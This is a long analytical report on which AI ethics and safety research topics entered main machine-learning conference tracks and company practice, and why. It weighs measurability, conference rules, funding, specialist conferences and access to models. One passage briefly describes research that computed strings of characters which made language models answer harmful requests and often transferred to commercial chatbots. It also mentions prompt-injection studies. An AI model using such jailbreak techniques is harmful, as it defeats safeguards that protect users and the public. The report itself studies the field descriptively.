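Frontier frameworks may be the wrong place to look for the influence of fairness research. Their purpose is to prevent catastrophes from general-purpose models, whereas fairness researchers have mostly studied decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or an advert for a flat. Discrimination laws apply to many of these decisions. A bank could routinely test its lending model for bias even if no AI developer's framework mentioned discrimination.

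Advertising provides good evidence for this objection. In June 2022 Meta settled a case in which the US Department of Justice accused it of breaking housing law by how its software chose who saw housing adverts. Meta agreed to stop using one of its tools for finding audiences. It also agreed to build a system that brings the mix of sexes and estimated races among the people who see an advert closer to the mix among the people the advertiser is trying to reach. It introduced the system for housing adverts in January 2023. This changed a working product, so it is stronger evidence of adoption than most of what model cards contain.

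Bias audits of hiring tools are an example of routine testing. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The employer must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

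The evidence on credit is weaker. McKinsey found that financial services and the technology, media and telecommunications sector were ahead of other industries in responsible AI. This is consistent with regulation having pushed banks to act, but the scores combine fairness with many other practices.

The same objection helps explain the low survey figures for fairness. Many organisations use AI to write code or summarise documents and may see little risk of discrimination in those uses. If every organisation that was reducing a risk also considered it relevant, about 73% of those that considered fairness relevant were working on it, compared with 96% for inaccuracy and 66% for unintended actions by AI systems. Work on fairness may therefore be reasonably common where managers see a need for it.

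So the absence of discrimination thresholds from frontier frameworks does not show that companies ignored fairness research. It is harder to say how much credit that research deserves. US employment guidelines from 1978 already compared selection rates the way New York's auditors do, and treated a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination. Friedler and her colleagues, who presented work at the first fairness workshop in 2014, based their definition of bias on the same rule. They made a legal idea precise enough for a computer to test, long after employers first had a reason to use it.

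## Institutional conditions that separated the topics that moved

Friedler and her colleagues' definition of bias suited conferences as well as companies, because a computer could check it. Other topics were much harder to measure. The topics also differed in how conference rules treated them, whether they had their own conference, how much money and how many senior people they attracted, and whether researchers could access the systems they wanted to study. These five conditions may explain why topics that all had workshops fared so differently.

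*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, by the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross (2005), offers a way to organise the conditions. It describes a movement as a group effort to pursue a research programme that others in the field resist. Frickel and Gross propose that a movement is more likely to start when high-status researchers are unhappy with the field's main ideas. They also propose that it is more likely to succeed if it has resources such as funding and jobs, if members can meet potential recruits regularly, and if they present their ideas in terms that matter to the rest of the field. Frickel told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, that new ideas are necessary but not enough, because the ideas that win are those whose supporters build networks and alliances.

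In this theory, workshops and separate conferences are places to meet recruits, and money, jobs and access to models are resources. Measurement counts partly as presentation, because a safety paper with a table of scores looks like ordinary machine learning. Conference rules can affect both presentation and resources.

### Measurability

Main-track referees often judge papers outside their own speciality. If a paper reports scores on a test that other researchers have used, a referee can compare those scores with earlier results without knowing the topic well.

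Research on adversarial examples shows how much a common test can help. In 2018 Anish Athalye and two colleagues examined nine defences that ICLR had just accepted, and broke six completely and a seventh in part. Each team had chosen the attacks for testing its own defence, and many of those attacks were too weak. RobustBench, which Francesco Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, runs the same set of attacks on every model and ranks the results. In one of its tests, the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps. A doctoral student with a new defence can run the test and show referees where the defence ranks.

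Adversarial examples were a large topic well before RobustBench launched in 2020, so RobustBench can't explain the early growth. Researchers may build a common benchmark because a topic is already popular.

Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers. Safety researchers were also more likely to analyse a model's internals (38% against 2%) and less likely to study people (1% against 11%). These figures fit the idea that main tracks favour measurable work. However, the study gives no comparable figures for other machine learning papers, most of which also report automated scores.

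Within ethics research, Silva and Oduro counted 949 papers on privacy and 883 on fairness in allocating things such as jobs and loans, topics that researchers can often study with standard datasets. They counted only 94 on involving communities in design and 58 on the people who label data and do similar work. The popular topics may have more researchers, but the unpopular ones are also harder to reduce to a score. Roytburg and Miller describe engineers complaining that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague to guide changes to a model.

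A benchmark doesn't guarantee that a research topic will grow. Researchers studying side effects had the SafeLife benchmark from 2019, but there is no evidence that their share of main-track papers rose. An agreed benchmark isn't essential either, since mechanistic interpretability grew rapidly for years without one.

Measurement can also change what a topic is about. At NeurIPS in 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues showed that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. They used the term "safetywashing" because a company could therefore appear to improve safety just by building a stronger model. A measurable version of a topic may enter the main track more easily, but it can leave out part of the original idea.

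### Conference rules

Conference organisers decide which subject areas authors can choose and what every paper must discuss. In 2020, 77 accepted NeurIPS papers (4%) had "social aspects of machine learning" as their main area. Such labels help chairs find suitable referees. Later calls for papers listed fairness, interpretability, privacy and safety under a similar heading, so authors could see that the main track was open to papers on these topics.

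NeurIPS also required every paper that year to discuss its possible good and bad effects on society. Reviewers could send papers to a team of ethics experts. These measures were much stronger than a workshop because they reached authors who had no interest in ethics.

Many of the statements contained very little. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected them from all 1,898 accepted papers and found an average length of 169 words. The shortest read only "Not applicable", while the longest, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, ran to 4,337 words and analysed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail.

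About 10% of papers effectively opted out. Ashurst and colleagues estimated this by reading all 361 statements of 60 words or fewer. They found 74 of these ambiguous, so the figure could be from 7% to 11%, depending on how one counts them. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications.

The statements also tended to be favourable. They averaged 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative", although word counts are a crude measure of what authors meant. In a separate survey, just under half of the authors who replied had spent less than an hour on their statement. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that authors had little incentive to do more, because the statements did not have to meet any quality standard.

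The requirement had no obvious effect on what people researched. The share of NeurIPS main-track papers with fairness keywords in their titles was lower in 2020 and 2021 than in 2019. But NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one conference, and research projects can take more than a year.

Authors also wrote mostly about familiar problems. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues studied 300 of the statements and found that 24% discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, and only 6% effects on workers. Bias, robustness and privacy had all had workshops by 2016. Those workshops may have made authors more aware of these problems, but years of news coverage may have done so too.

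In 2021 the chairs replaced the statement with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. Before doing so, they considered an author survey and views from a 2020 NeurIPS workshop, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*. Its organisers included Ashurst and the FAT/ML co-founder Solon Barocas. This is unusually direct evidence that a workshop influenced the main track, but the influence was on a form that authors fill in, not on the topics they study.

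Separate tracks may help unusual topics more. NeurIPS opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 and accepted RobustBench to it that year. ICML has had a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, since 2024, and NeurIPS added one in 2025. One of ICML's first position papers proposed that AI companies promise not to ban or sue researchers who test their models in good faith. A referee who expected an experiment might well have rejected it.

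NeurIPS (2026) also has a journal track with 88 papers this year, including one on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. But these tracks all opened too late to explain the growth of research on fairness or explanation methods. Like workshops, they could keep unusual work out of the main programme.

### Separate conferences

A specialist conference can recruit referees who understand work that referees at a general conference would struggle to judge. FAccT and the conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES) both began in 2018. Security researchers gained the conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) in 2023. One of its founders, Nicolas Papernot, had helped organise the 2017 NeurIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security, and a FAT/ML organiser had likewise helped start a conference.

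The ethics conferences' share of ethics papers fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025, which is evidence against the idea that specialist conferences draw papers away from the main tracks.

Part of the fall occurred because other conferences grew faster. If each group of conferences had kept publishing ethics papers at its old rate, the share at ethics conferences would still have fallen to about 37%. But Silva and Oduro's figures also imply that machine learning and language conferences became more open to ethics research, which rose from roughly 3% of their papers in the first three years to between 4% and 5% in the next three. This is good evidence that ethics research was not generally moving from those conferences to ethics conferences, though not for every topic, since more than half of the papers on racial harm appeared at ethics conferences.

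Safety research is the best evidence that a topic can grow without its own conference. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, safety had no separate conference in 2021 but had regular workshops and panels at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. Its share of main-track papers then rose faster than the share for ethics. Between 2020 and 2025, 97% of safety papers appeared at machine learning or language conferences, and only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences.

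The lack of a specialist conference may even have helped, because safety researchers who wanted a fully reviewed publication had to write for general referees. However, many could instead publish online without any conference.

### Money and people

Grants give researchers time to work on a topic before universities or companies will pay for it. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes this gift as part of a turning point for the field. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, began a programme on AI risk soon afterwards and had given $330 million by 2023, for work including conferences, fellowships and academic research. It has granted more than $205 million since January 2024, according to Transformer, which receives most of its own funding from the foundation.

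Some donors support workshops directly. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offers researchers workshops, competitions and fellowships. At *Trustworthy AI for Good*, an ICML workshop held in July 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation paid for a prize and travel grants for papers on cooperation among AI systems. The organisers had made cooperation one of their two special themes, and someone from the foundation sat on the panel.

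Organizers may have chosen a workshop's theme before they had the money for it. But a sponsor could get a topic into the call for papers even if few researchers were interested in it, so anyone using workshops to forecast adoption would need to know who paid for them.

Funding doesn't always bring a topic into the main track. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects, including one on robustness, led by Percy Liang at Stanford, and one at MIRI on aligning superintelligent systems. Robustness became a large main-track topic, but agent foundations, MIRI's main subject, did not, even though Open Philanthropy later helped to fund MIRI too. The Cooperative AI Foundation has existed since 2021, but Silva and Oduro found only 19 papers on multi-agent safety in six years. However, they probably classed many papers on cooperation as ordinary machine learning.

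Governments have funded several of these topics too. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme on explainable AI in 2017, three years before interpretability papers became more common at NeurIPS. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon announced $20 million for fairness research. FAccT had already held its first meeting, so the funding may have followed researchers' interest as much as it created it.

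Researchers cannot easily tell what would have happened without a particular grant. Campos and Schiff describe a dispute over the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI. Critics argued that the money sped up dangerous progress, while defenders replied that OpenAI would have raised it elsewhere. The effect of sponsoring a workshop is equally hard to judge, because the organisers might have found another sponsor or used an unpaid programme.

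Senior supporters can help a topic in ways that money can't. CSER lists Liang as an organiser of the 2016 NIPS workshop *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*. By 2021 he and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, a co-author of the datasheets paper, were two of the four NeurIPS chairs who announced the new checklist. People who had worked on reliability and documentation were therefore helping to set rules for the whole conference, though they were probably appointed more for their general standing in machine learning than for their workshop activities.

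Influential people can also make a topic fashionable. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. His centre promotes its own research priorities, so he isn't neutral. But two researchers who work on the subject, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, made a similar point more cheerfully in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Companies can also reduce their support, and Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of this work.

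A researcher who joins an AI company may be able to change how it tests its models but not to publish the results. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a decade of donations created a supply of people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers, and said it affected which projects people would take on. Companies can therefore adopt a topic such as dangerous-capability evaluations while main conference tracks publish very little about it.

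### Access to models

Researchers can study a language model in much more detail if they can download it. With the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), they can switch off parts of it, retrain it, or calculate how a small change to a request would affect the answer. Paid access to a company's model usually lets them only send requests and read the answers.

Several university-led projects in 2023 depended on downloadable models. Andy Zou and colleagues used them to calculate strings of odd characters that made a model answer harmful requests, and found that the same strings often worked on commercial chatbots. At Stanford, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues developed a way to train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. They tested it on models with up to 6 billion parameters, small enough for a university to train. The first project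 was an example of red-teaming and the second of alignment training, which became two of the three largest safety topics in Silva and Oduro's study.

The timing fits too, because Meta released the first of its Llama models to researchers in February 2023 and safety's share of papers nearly tripled the following year. But ChatGPT had come out less than three months earlier, and its popularity could have prompted much of the same research.

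Interpretability offers somewhat better evidence, since it depended on access to models' internals before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, and Kevin Meng and colleagues used it for their 2022 study of where a model stores facts. They could not have done the study through a service that returned only text.

Some topics could be studied without access to a model's weights. Perez and Ribeiro studied prompt injection through OpenAI's paid service for GPT-3. Researchers in agent foundations mostly need no model at all, so lack of access can't explain why their topic stayed small.

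Limited access to models may explain the shortage of papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, which are most useful on new models before release. Few academics can test such models, and they can't build their own. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took over 100,000 specialised chips, while a handful was enough for a language model less than a decade earlier. David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the best models. But some company employees reported having little more access than academics.

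### Where the theory fits badly

Frickel and Gross's theory explains agent foundations fairly well. The subject had donors, a devoted community and prominent supporters, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its weakness was presentation, because papers about idealised agents had little to do with the systems most conference researchers were building. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presented some of the same worries as faults in ordinary machine learning, such as a cleaning robot that breaks things. Campos and Schiff credit this kind of research with helping to bring safety into mainstream academia.

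The theory is less useful for topics that met little resistance. Main tracks accepted early papers on differential privacy and adversarial examples before the workshops of 2016, so neither topic clearly counts as a movement by Frickel and Gross's definition. The theory is also about success among researchers, not in companies, so it can't explain why developers adopted dangerous-capability evaluations that hardly any conference had published.

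*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) criticises the theory for listing general conditions without saying much about how they work. That is a problem here because "resources" can have opposite effects. A grant to a university should produce more papers, whereas a job at a company may produce fewer papers and more use of the idea. Frickel himself told Muehlhauser that case studies reveal little about the broader forces behind movements, and that he wanted more comparisons.

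### Eight topics compared

The table below is a rough comparison of this kind. It leaves out conference rules because most of them applied to every topic. "Usable models" means university researchers could get the systems they needed. The entries for papers and company use cover the period up to 2026.

| Topic | Easy to measure | Own conference | Dedicated funding | Usable models | Share of main-track papers | Company use |
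|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rose (doubtful) | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Partly, from 2023 | Unclear | Yes | No clear rise | Not shown |
| Adversarial examples | Yes | Partly, from 2023 | Yes | Yes | Rose | Yes, but late |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Rose | Yes |
| Reward learning | Yes | No | Yes, largely from companies | Yes | Rose | Yes |
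| Side effects | Partly | No | Unclear | Yes | Not shown | Yes (doubtful) |
| Agent foundations | No | No | Yes | Not needed | Did not rise | Only corrigibility, and its source is uncertain |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Partly | No | Yes, largely from companies and governments | Rarely | Very few papers | Yes |

All four topics whose share rose were at least partly measurable, and university researchers could study them with the models available. Privacy and side effects also met both conditions but didn't grow, so the conditions may help a topic into the main track without guaranteeing its growth. Having a separate conference wasn't clearly connected to growth. The effect of funding is hard to judge because nearly every topic had some.

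Company use follows a different pattern. The largest developers adopted dangerous-capability evaluations even though the topic lacked usable models and had very few papers. These developers had their own models and needed the results to decide whether to release them.

Even these patterns could easily be coincidences. Four conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, twice the number of topics in the table. Several conditions also arrived together. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both safety and ethics research to the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to use AI systems in practice. Large donations and many of the first workshops date from the same years. In 2023 the conditions changed together again, as researchers gained better downloadable models, governments set up safety institutes, and companies competed to sell chatbots.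 To separate these influences, researchers would need many more topics, including some that gained one condition at a time.
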